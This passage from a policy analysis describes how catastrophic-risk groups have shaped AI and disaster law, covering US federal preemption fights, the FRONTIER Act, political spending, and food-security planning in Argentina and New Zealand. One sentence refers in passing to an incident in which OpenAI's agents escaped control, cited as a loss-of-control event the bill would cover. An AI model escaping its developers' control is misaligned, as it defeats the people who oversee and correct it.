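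Some people who study these laws are moving into the institutions that apply them. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, has joined Anthropic, one of the companies that must file those reports. SB 53 leaves open how much detail a framework or an incident report should contain, so a researcher at the Office of Emergency Services could have as much effect on what the law achieves as the groups that lobbied for it.

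## Washington: advisers, federal bills and the attempt to override state laws

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models, but Congress could override all three with a single law. Parts of the technology industry have pressed it to do so since 2025. Safety groups in Washington have spent much of their time trying to prevent this or to get strong federal rules in exchange. Some were there years earlier because the federal government has powers over AI that no state has.

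### What only the federal government can do

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, because officials were worried about the model's hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. States have no such power over exports. The administration didn't need a new law, but Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the order's legal basis may have been weak because Congress did not design export controls for AI models.

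Officials also use export controls to decide which computer chips Chinese companies can buy. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. A decision of that size could affect competition between American and Chinese developers far more than a state disclosure law.

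Federal agencies can test models using classified knowledge of weapons and hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already works with the leading developers on a voluntary basis. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. Only the federal government can make treaties, which need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so states could not make a binding agreement with China on AI themselves.

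Congress can override state law in two ways. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than the federal rules, or it can set a minimum, which displaces only weaker state laws. Lawyers call the second approach "floor preemption".

The federal government is harder and more expensive to influence than a state legislature. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature, so opponents can block it at any of these steps. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the main AI proposal of 2026 would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its authors had not split it up. Members of Congress are also busy, and ControlAI met far fewer of them than it did Canadian lawmakers.

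### Horizon fellows and their critics

Groups can also influence Congress by supplying it with staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, pays specialists in AI and biosecurity to work as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for a fixed term. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Most of the foundation's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

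In October 2023, Politico investigated the Horizon fellowship programme in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* and found more than a dozen AI fellows. The three senators leading on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that develop advanced AI.

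Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the outside expertise that Congress relied on. It had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology since 2019, and more than $15 million to RAND in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, circulated a plan for AI licences and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Several more AI policy think tanks had recently opened in Washington. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, linked most of them to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and treats preventing AI catastrophe as a priority.

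Critics told Politico that the network served a narrow agenda. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licences would protect the largest companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress would act on AI only once and choose the wrong problem. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, objected to fellows working on subjects in which their funder had a policy interest.

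Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue policy goals, select applicants for their views on long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied any financial motive and argued that rules for frontier models would burden large companies most. RAND said its funders could not influence its findings. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" and that the programme valued ideological diversity.

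The claim that the network served the leading AI companies now looks weaker for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Congress never required licences, and by 2025 OpenAI's president was paying for election campaigns against strict AI regulation. Anthropic and its chief executive have given money to the political campaign for regulation. Stretton's objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Voters and other senators should be able to find out who pays a fellow, and full disclosure would place little burden on Horizon.

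The fellows' effect on policy is harder to determine. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation for donors, found that every fellow had obtained a placement and that everyone who had finished was still working in policy or public service. This is good evidence of lasting access, but not of influence on a particular law. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that fellows have at times worked on policies that matter to effective altruists, many of whom support limits on chip exports to China. But many others in Washington wanted those limits for military reasons.

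### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress passed a law on catastrophic risk in general before AI became a major political issue. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. They led their parties on the Senate's homeland security committee, which gave the bill an unusually easy start. Congress added it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, and President Biden signed it that December.

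The Act requires officials to assess the risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and emerging technologies, and to repeat the assessment every ten years. They must also write a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe and test it in an exercise.

RAND published the first assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline, and found that the overall risk had been rising, largely because of hazards people create or worsen. The assessment gives officials a reason to act but doesn't oblige them to. The strategy and the exercise could save more lives, but they depend on an emergency agency that lost many of its staff in 2025, while the president talked of abolishing it. Portman retired from the Senate days after the bill became law. A new advocacy group, Global Shield, has since pressed the government to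 carry out the law, the kind of follow-up Hilton recommended after the British work on risk assessment.

Existential-risk researchers can reasonably claim some credit for the law's ideas, because its central terms come from their field. But this does not show that any one group got the bill passed. Portman and Peters had the power to advance it, and it met little opposition because it put no duties on companies and cost little. AI bills have fared very differently.

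### An executive order that lasted less than 15 months

Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 was a bigger but short-lived success for people worried about catastrophic risk. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It also began work on screening purchases of synthetic DNA. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order.

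An executive order needs only the president's signature, so a think tank with good contacts in the White House can get results in months, but the next president can cancel the order just as easily. The Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule on reporting, but it had not finished the rule by then.

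Some of the work survived. The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test models, but renamed it CAISI. Laws in friendly states proved more durable than Biden's executive order. California and New York used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in their own laws, so developers above it again have to disclose their safety work, though now mainly to the public and state officials.

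### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy opened in Washington in 2023 to lobby Congress for binding rules. In April 2024 it published a model bill that would have required licences for the most dangerous AI systems, but Congress did not take it up. By spring 2025 the group was running out of money, and its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed publicly for donations. He argued that funders gave too much to research and too little to advocacy. The group closed in mid-2025.

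Donors may have had sound reasons for refusing. A licensing bill had little chance in a Congress with Republican majorities, and other organisations were also lobbying on AI. But the group's staff had spent two years getting to know congressional offices, and much of the value of those relationships was lost when it closed, as also happened when the British APPG lost its secretariat. The group closed just as Congress was debating whether to ban state AI laws, and a year later members of both parties were writing binding rules for frontier developers. A financial reserve might have kept it open until then.

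### Attempts to override state laws without a federal standard

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal safety rules. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against the provision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns for AI safeguards, joined 140 organisations in opposing it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even the provision's leading supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

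Republican leaders then tried to put a similar measure into the defence bill, but dropped it in December 2025. MacKenzie reports in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* that more than 290 state lawmakers had written to Congress against it. Faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers had also sent letters. Existential-risk groups were a small part of this coalition and probably could not have won either fight alone, since attorneys general and unions have far more influence over most members of Congress.

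President Trump next tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In a framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

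The task force soon joined a case against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department intervened two weeks later. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counts this as the task force's first win, because the state agreed to pause enforcement the same day and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration therefore got a state law changed without a court deciding whether it was valid. Other states may prefer to compromise too, though California, New York and Illinois have kept their laws on frontier AI.

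Technology companies argue that differences between state laws slow the use of AI. Their trade association, CCIA, estimates that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, so small businesses may find compliance difficult. Compliance is much less of a problem under the three frontier laws, which are nearly identical and mainly affect very large companies.

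### The FRONTIER Act and the safety groups

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the ten-year ban, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Their Great American AI Act would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Licensed auditors would have checked compliance every six months, and fines would have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill would also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

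Bullock called this draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Courts would probably have applied the ban to more than the three frontier laws. The ban could have removed rules on training data and child safety, and would have blocked stronger laws from 2027 to 2029, when the risks might be greater. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the trade-union federation AFL-CIO among the ban's critics, and two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed the attempt but wanted states to keep leading, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

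On 23 July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a revised version of the safety provisions, with two co-sponsors from each party. It applied only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, it would have barred states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reports. States would have kept their laws on privacy, child protection and the use of AI.

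The bill went further than any state law in several ways. It would have required developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures were good enough, whereas an Illinois auditor only checks whether a company keeps its promises. It would apparently also have made loss of control a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents, which California's law may not cover.

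The bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the developer could have challenged it in court. No other federal official could have restricted a frontier model on those grounds. The bill would therefore have replaced improvised measures, like the export order against Fable 5, with a procedure that companies could understand in advance.

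Most safety groups that commented preferred the new version. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office collected their praise in *What They're Saying*, so the selection is favourable, but several of the statements include reservations.

| Group | View of the FRONTIER Act in July and August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Encode, co-sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53 | A step in the right direction, with important problems left |
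| Institute for Law & AI (Bullock) | By far the best AI safety bill yet, with some flaws |
| AVERI, which works on AI auditing | The strongest federal proposal, but state laws should stay until replacements are ready |
| Public Knowledge, a consumer group | Supported it after opposing the June draft |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Better than the draft, but needed critical changes |

Some groups accepted a federal standard because they doubted that states could regulate AI adequately. Bullock notes that AI companies in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete by being lenient, and that the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules against this. xAI can satisfy California's law with a very general safety framework. A federal agency could set minimum standards for auditors and safety frameworks, and build expertise before an emergency. The June draft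 would have raised CAISI's annual budget from $15 million to $100 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The Alliance for Secure AI also came to favour a federal framework. Its senior policy manager argued in Fortune (2026) that developers lacked clear legal duties and agencies lacked formal direction.

This argument assumes that the agency will use its powers. Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If the federal regulator is weak and stronger state laws are banned, the public could be worse off than under the state laws alone.

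Americans for Responsible Innovation raised a more immediate problem in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, which is that the bill would have overridden state laws at once, while a market of licensed auditors would take years to develop. The July version's ban on state laws was narrower than June's, but it was permanent because the three-year limit had been removed. Congress could avoid a gap in regulation by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement was working. The group also objected that developers would still decide for themselves whether to release a risky model. This is harder to address because many lawmakers and companies would oppose a licensing system.

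### How state laws helped in Washington

Obernolte and Trahan took some of their June text almost word for word from SB 53, according to Bullock. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act keeps their computing threshold and their basic definition of a catastrophe. As the policy spread vertically, from the states to Congress, federal drafters did not have to invent terms or persuade companies that the duties were workable, because companies had already accepted them in the states.

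State laws also gave safety groups something to bargain with. Industry wanted one national rule, and had more reason to want it as more states passed laws. In 2025 its allies in Congress tried to override state laws without offering anything in return, and failed. A year later Obernolte was offering audits, incident reports and fines. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the June draft came out just after the Illinois legislature passed its bill.

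Anthropic's Mythos model also contributed to the change. Trahan wrote that its hacking abilities had persuaded her to support a bill, and the White House also became more interested in safety after Mythos. But the state laws probably influenced what members of Congress wrote once they decided to act. Without those laws, Mythos might have led only to a cybersecurity law.

This kind of bargaining position is useful only while states can still pass laws. If Congress permanently bans new state laws, safety groups will have less to offer in the next negotiation, even if the first federal law is good. This is a strong reason to prefer a federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states exceed them over one that prohibits stricter state laws.

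### Election spending

Money became a much larger part of the argument in August 2025, when investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new network of political funds that wanted light federal regulation. Supporters of stricter rules set up a rival network, Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

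Brad Carson co-founded Public First and is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has criticised the FRONTIER Act. The connection is relevant to that criticism, though Carson's objections don't obviously favour Anthropic.

The table gives the totals from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two races were still undecided.

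| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million in support |

Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Public First and Leading the Future spent more on that contest than on any other. Public First, which backed Bores, outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so spending alone does not explain the result. But the campaign against Bores also hurt Leading the Future, as OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million.

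The win rate was 85% for Leading the Future's candidates and 59% for Public First's, but the difference is a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future supported many politicians in safe seats who would have won anyway. Both networks also largely avoided close races in November. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI funds had gone to contested general elections by late October.

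Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, a leading supporter of Colorado's AI law. Wiener brings detailed knowledge of frontier AI law to Congress, and may help the safety groups more than several members who only vote with them. It is unclear whether Public First's money decided either race. Voters had separately turned against the industry over issues such as jobs and data centres. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

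Winning candidates don't always do what their funders want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who later endorsed state AI regulation. The network also backed a losing Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, normally a safe state for the party. A closely linked fund spent $4.8 million there, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

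### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which gave the states much of what they had asked for.

| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws that would give way | Laws that specifically regulate AI development | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Laws less protective than the federal one |
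| Stronger state frontier laws | Overridden | Overridden | Remain |
| Time limit on preemption | Three years | None | Full text not yet released |

According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

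Floor preemption would let California or New York respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress, but courts or officials would have to decide which laws are "more protective". For example, a state might give companies one day to report an incident, but only if someone dies, while the federal law gives them three days and covers every loss of control. The state law would then have a stricter deadline but narrower coverage. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by requiring judges to compare each duty separately.

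The change also removes the main thing industry wanted from the bill. If stronger state laws survive, companies still face different rules in different states, and some may stop supporting the federal duties. Trahan's bill may therefore be better for safety but harder to pass. Democrats will have 56 senators, so they need at least four Republicans to reach 60. With every member voting, overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

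The FRONTIER Act has not reached the House floor, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. Trahan can reintroduce it. None of the three speakers at a 1 December panel expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). One of them was Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill failed in March after the White House opposed it. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session, and thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

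Safety groups have better access to Congress than they had in 2025. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress after AI incidents. It resembles a British all-party parliamentary group, but its members can introduce bills more easily, and some will sit in the new majority. Democrats will also hold 30 of the 50 governorships, so more states may pass frontier AI laws while Congress negotiates.

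Limits on chip exports may become law sooner than any of this. House leaders of both parties support adding them to this year's defence bill. Some people in the existential-risk field have wanted such limits for years, but recent support for them grew largely because of a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent.

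## Locally based groups in smaller countries

A group in Buenos Aires or Wellington has almost no influence over American chip exports, but its own government decides who gets food and fuel if trade stops, and can prepare for that without Washington's agreement. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which works on catastrophic risks in Spain and Latin America, argues similarly in its theory of change that no country can protect all of humanity alone, so every country has to be ready to protect its own citizens.

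ORCG tried this in Argentina, where it asked the government to plan for a famine caused by a sudden loss of sunlight. The case is unusually easy to check because a senior official replied to the group in print and the government has since published the plan that the group hoped to change.

### Argentina and the loss of sunlight

ORCG began work in February 2023. That April, while still called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, it published *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction*. The study covers events that throw huge amounts of dust or soot into the upper atmosphere, such as a very large volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. The particles would block sunlight, and the resulting cold and drought could ruin harvests for years. In the most severe case it describes, 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the Earth by 7 to 15°C and cut the calories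 from the world's crops by 80 to 90%, and about three-quarters of the world's people could starve within two years. Even the smallest war it considers would cut calories by 7%, more than any fall since the UN's food agency began keeping records.

The study puts the yearly chance of a nuclear war at about 1%, of a supervolcanic eruption at about 0.01% and of a giant asteroid impact at about 0.0001%. On those figures nuclear war accounts for about 99% of the total, and the chance of one during a five-year planning period is

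1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

The chance of a famine is lower, because a small nuclear war might produce little soot and researchers disagree about how much would reach the upper atmosphere. But even a 1% chance over five years of losing most of the world's harvest would be high for a danger missing from a national disaster plan.

ORCG was only partly a local group in Argentina. Five members of Effective Altruism Norway who argued for working in small countries wrote about the Nordic region because they knew it well. ORCG instead chose Argentina from a table comparing Latin American countries on supply chains, political stability, government effectiveness and ability to feed themselves in a nuclear winter. Argentina, Uruguay and Chile came out as priorities, and Argentina could produce the most food. The group shared a language with Argentine officials, but it gave a Baltimore address in a later journal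 article. The study also says Argentina has rail links to six neighbouring countries, though it has only five neighbours.

Interviews partly made up for this distance. ORCG spoke to 11 people, including Matthew Boyd, a New Zealand researcher, and four members of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food after a global catastrophe. Academics who knew about plant physiology, algae and fish farming helped judge which of the foreign specialists' ideas would work in Argentina.

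Four of the study's eight recommendations are that the government plan for drinking water, write rules for rationing, keep trade open and prepare a single strategy for informing the public. The other four would raise food production. Argentina would feed people with crops that now go to animals and biofuel, and grow hardier crops on more land and in simple greenhouses. It would also revive its seaweed industry, expand fishing, and convert factories to make sugar from plant fibre and protein from methane.

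A rationing law costs little to draft and would also be useful in a smaller crisis. Converting a paper mill would cost far more and would need engineering trials first. Keeping trade open is only partly up to Argentina, since its neighbours might stop exporting.

ORCG also asked for a working group from several departments and named the offices that could take part. Knowledge of one country probably helped most here, because a general paper on nuclear winter can recommend greenhouses but wouldn't identify which Argentine agricultural office should plan them.

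### What the Argentine government did

The request reached Silvia La Ruffa, then executive secretary of SINAGIR, the national system for disaster risk and civil protection. In a foreword to the study, written in June 2023, she acknowledged that the national plan did not cover the threat. She invited the group to register with SINAGIR and join its advisory council of civil-society organisations, and hoped that the group's recommendations would feed into the next plan, for 2024–2030. The foreword is strong evidence of access, because La Ruffa was in charge of the plan and acknowledged the gap in it.

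That December, ORCG (2023) also reported that it had written a chapter on extreme food catastrophes, which became part of the working manual of SINAGIR's commission on information and risk scenarios. This is the group's own claim, though the foreword makes it plausible. A working manual guides the people who draft a plan but doesn't oblige them to include anything.

Javier Milei had become president four days before ORCG posted that account. His government reorganised the ministries, and SINAGIR reduced its technical commissions from 19 to ten in the name of efficiency. The head of the Federal Emergency Agency became executive secretary. Officials presented a new plan, now covering 2025–2029, to the national council in August 2025, and the security minister approved it on 14 April 2026 in the Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional's *Resolución 334/2026* (2026).

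SINAGIR's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres 2025-2029* (2026) rates each region's exposure to earthquakes, eruptions, floods, fires, droughts, chemical accidents and epidemics, among other hazards. Its hazard tables, diagnosis and objectives do not mention nuclear winter, an abrupt loss of sunlight or a global famine. The commission whose manual contained ORCG's chapter still exists and has been enlarged, but its 17 objectives cover data, risk maps, warnings and education. The plan's pages on volcanoes cover Argentina's 39 active ones and ash blowing in from Chile. They treat ash that stays in the atmosphere as a secondary effect that mainly endangers aircraft.

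So ORCG had no visible effect on the plan it set out to change. The obvious explanation is the change of government, which ORCG could hardly have prevented. But a famine that has never happened was also always likely to get less attention than earthquakes, and Argentina has neglected even those. The plan's drafters admit that the country has never taken earthquakes as seriously as it should, because they usually strike away from the most populated areas, although one destroyed San Juan in 1944 and killed 10,000 people.

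Drought is an example of how a danger to the food supply gets into the plan. SINAGIR created a drought commission in 2022, during a run of dry years that lasted from 2020 to 2023. Several agencies had been monitoring drought together since 2018 and publishing a joint monthly bulletin, so the commission had staff, data and a routine from the start. Its reports supported declarations of agricultural emergency in 2022 and 2023.

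OMEGA, which monitors agricultural emergencies, was one of the two offices chosen to run the drought commission. ORCG had named OMEGA as an office that could prepare for a loss of sunlight. Asking the commission to add one extreme scenario to its work would be a much smaller request than asking for a new hazard in the national plan. It could also succeed sooner, because the plan requires the commissions to write annual programmes.

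The research is still available, although the contact with La Ruffa has ended. *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear* (Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis et al., 2024) models how Argentina could feed itself. According to ORCG's summary, adapting in time could turn a national famine into a surplus large enough for the country to keep exporting to its neighbours. The Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture lists the original study in its online catalogue under the title *Food security in Argentina in the event of an abrupt reduction of sunlight*, which shows only that an official body thought it worth listing. But an Argentine official who becomes interested after the next food shock will be able to start from Spanish-language work on Argentina rather than from a global model.

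### New Zealand's food and fuel

Boyd runs Adapt Research, a small New Zealand company that studies how the country could survive a catastrophe elsewhere. ORCG called Boyd's work on islands as potential refuges an essential basis for its own study. Research from New Zealand thus reached an Argentine official through a Spanish-speaking group, with no help from either government.

New Zealand has a reason to be interested in existential risk. *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues, 2017) cites a model in which a war with 4,000 nuclear weapons cools the Earth by about 8°C and stops people growing food for four to five years. Some people might survive in parts of Australia and New Zealand, but precariously. The report stresses how uncertain such models are.

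Boyd and Nick Wilson, a public health researcher at the University of Otago, have asked the government to plan for the loss of overseas trade as well as for the cold of a nuclear winter. In 2023, they and a colleague estimated that the food New Zealand normally exports could feed its population several times over. They estimated that even in a severe nuclear winter, there would be enough if the country stopped exporting food.

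National fuel data suggest that New Zealand's farmers might be unable to harvest or deliver their food, even though a global crop model shows the country with plenty. Its farms, trucks and milk tankers run largely on diesel, and it has imported all its refined fuel since its only refinery closed in 2022. The most useful request to ministers may therefore concern diesel stocks, or crops that farmers can turn into fuel, rather than food itself.

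Officials already knew the subject. In 1987 the New Zealand Planning Council, a government advisory body, published a study of what a northern nuclear war would do to the country. Part of the compensation that France paid for bombing the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, funded the study. Boyd and Wilson have updated that work and extended it to other catastrophes. Their papers are outputs, and Adapt Research could claim an outcome only if it could point to a fuel reserve or an emergency plan that changed because of them.

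### Why preparation suits a small country better than rules for AI developers

The Argentine and New Zealand proposals have a practical advantage over most AI policy because each government can carry them out inside its own borders. Argentina's ministers can decide what farmers may plant, how shops ration bread and where grain goes, and they can test a plan in an exercise. The plan makes Argentines safer even if no other country copies it, and a country with a surplus can feed others. The measures also help in lesser emergencies, such as a closed shipping route or a failed harvest, so ministers who doubt nuclear winter still have a reason to support them.

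Preparations such as a grain reserve do nothing to prevent a nuclear war or to stop a foreign company from losing control of its AI system.

Rules for AI developers suit a small country less well because, like Britain, it can restrict sales of a model but can't control how a company trains the model abroad. A small country in the EU has more influence because it votes on EU rules that developers already follow. Pour Demain works on those rules from Switzerland, which has no vote on them.

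ORCG has tried to influence EU policy through Spain. In 2023 Spain was preparing a "regulatory sandbox", the first test of how officials would enforce the EU's AI Act. Companies would be able to try out the rules with a regulator's help for about three years. Guillem Bas posted the group's suggestions that April, according to his list of posts. *Proposals for the AI Regulatory Sandbox in Spain* included outside audits, tests to detect and evaluate frontier models, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. These are sensible requests, but a Spanish sandbox can cover only the companies that take part, and the developers of the most capable models are mostly American.

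ORCG later joined several working groups on the EU's Code of Practice. Its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act* welcomed the final agreement, but that is weak evidence that ORCG shaped the law. Many other participants were asking for similar things, so ORCG probably made little difference in Brussels. By contrast, few other groups were asking Argentina to plan for nuclear winter.

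Funders nonetheless found the AI work easier to support. ORCG's *2024: a year of consolidation* (2024) reported that its AI projects were funded until the end of 2025, while shortages threatened its other work. That work included a survey of laboratory safety needs in nine Latin American countries and a report on catastrophic risks in the region, with a prologue by former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo. ORCG published an emergency funding appeal on 30 April 2025. The projects that needed money included a workshop to identify biological threats based on local conditions and produce free training materials.

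This doesn't fit well with the theory that groups choose governments according to their powers. ORCG had its clearest local advantage in food and public health, but it had secure funding for AI, where Spain and Latin America have less control. Donors may have good reason to fund AI work if they think AI is by far the greatest danger. But a donor who wants to support work in smaller countries should probably fund the subjects those countries can act on.

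### Australia's AI safety institute

Small and medium-sized countries can still do some useful work on AI. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity concerned with long-term risks, campaigned for a national AI safety institute and binding rules on AI. It helped organise Australians for AI Safety, a network of researchers and members of the public that asked politicians for both before the May 2025 federal election.

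In November 2025 the Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute and gave it A$29.9 million. The following month the government published a national AI plan that relied mainly on existing laws and left out the mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI that it had proposed in 2024. Good Ancestors got the institute it wanted but not the binding rules.

The government had its own reasons to set up an institute. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Australia had joined a statement supporting cooperation between such institutes, and Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada had all set one up. Ministers would probably have followed their allies eventually. The charity most plausibly helped by reminding them of the commitment, so that they acted sooner. Having the institute a year earlier could still be valuable in a field that changes so quickly, but the announcement alone doesn't show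 how long the government would otherwise have taken.

An institute suits Australia better than strict rules for foreign developers would. Its staff can test models, advise ministers after an incident and take part in international work, none of which requires a frontier company to be based in Australia. But they do need developers to cooperate. Even Britain's much larger institute relies on companies' goodwill, and Australian testers will have little leverage because they have less money and a smaller market behind them.

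### Finland as a diplomatic champion

A small state can also try to persuade other governments directly. Finland's foreign ministry paid for the report by Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues, who worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They held three workshops in Oxford and at the ministry in Helsinki. More than 50 researchers and policymakers helped them choose three proposals from 107.

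The team first removed duplicates, ideas that were too vague and ideas that only one particular actor could pursue. It then scored the rest on difficulty, benefit and how much money the problem already attracted. This cut the list to 17, then six, then three. The method suited a report for diplomats in general, but it ruled out anything that only Finland, which had paid for the work, was well placed to do. The tasks left on the list needed many other countries to take part.

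One proposal was to agree rules for research on cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Such cooling could reduce climate risks but create others, such as a jump in temperatures if a country suddenly stopped its programme. Another proposal was to make and rehearse international plans for pandemics engineered to be worse than natural ones. The last was to build attention and support for reducing existential risk, through UN statements, reports, training courses and perhaps a new UN office.

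Some progress has followed on each subject, though other countries and organisations led it.

| Proposal | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Rules for research on reflecting sunlight | Switzerland proposed UN work on the subject in 2019 and 2024, but could not get agreement either time |
| Plans and exercises for engineered pandemics | Non-profit organisations ran several exercises with current and former officials, including at the Munich Security Conference |
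| International attention to existential risk | UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, after talks led by the Netherlands and Jamaica |
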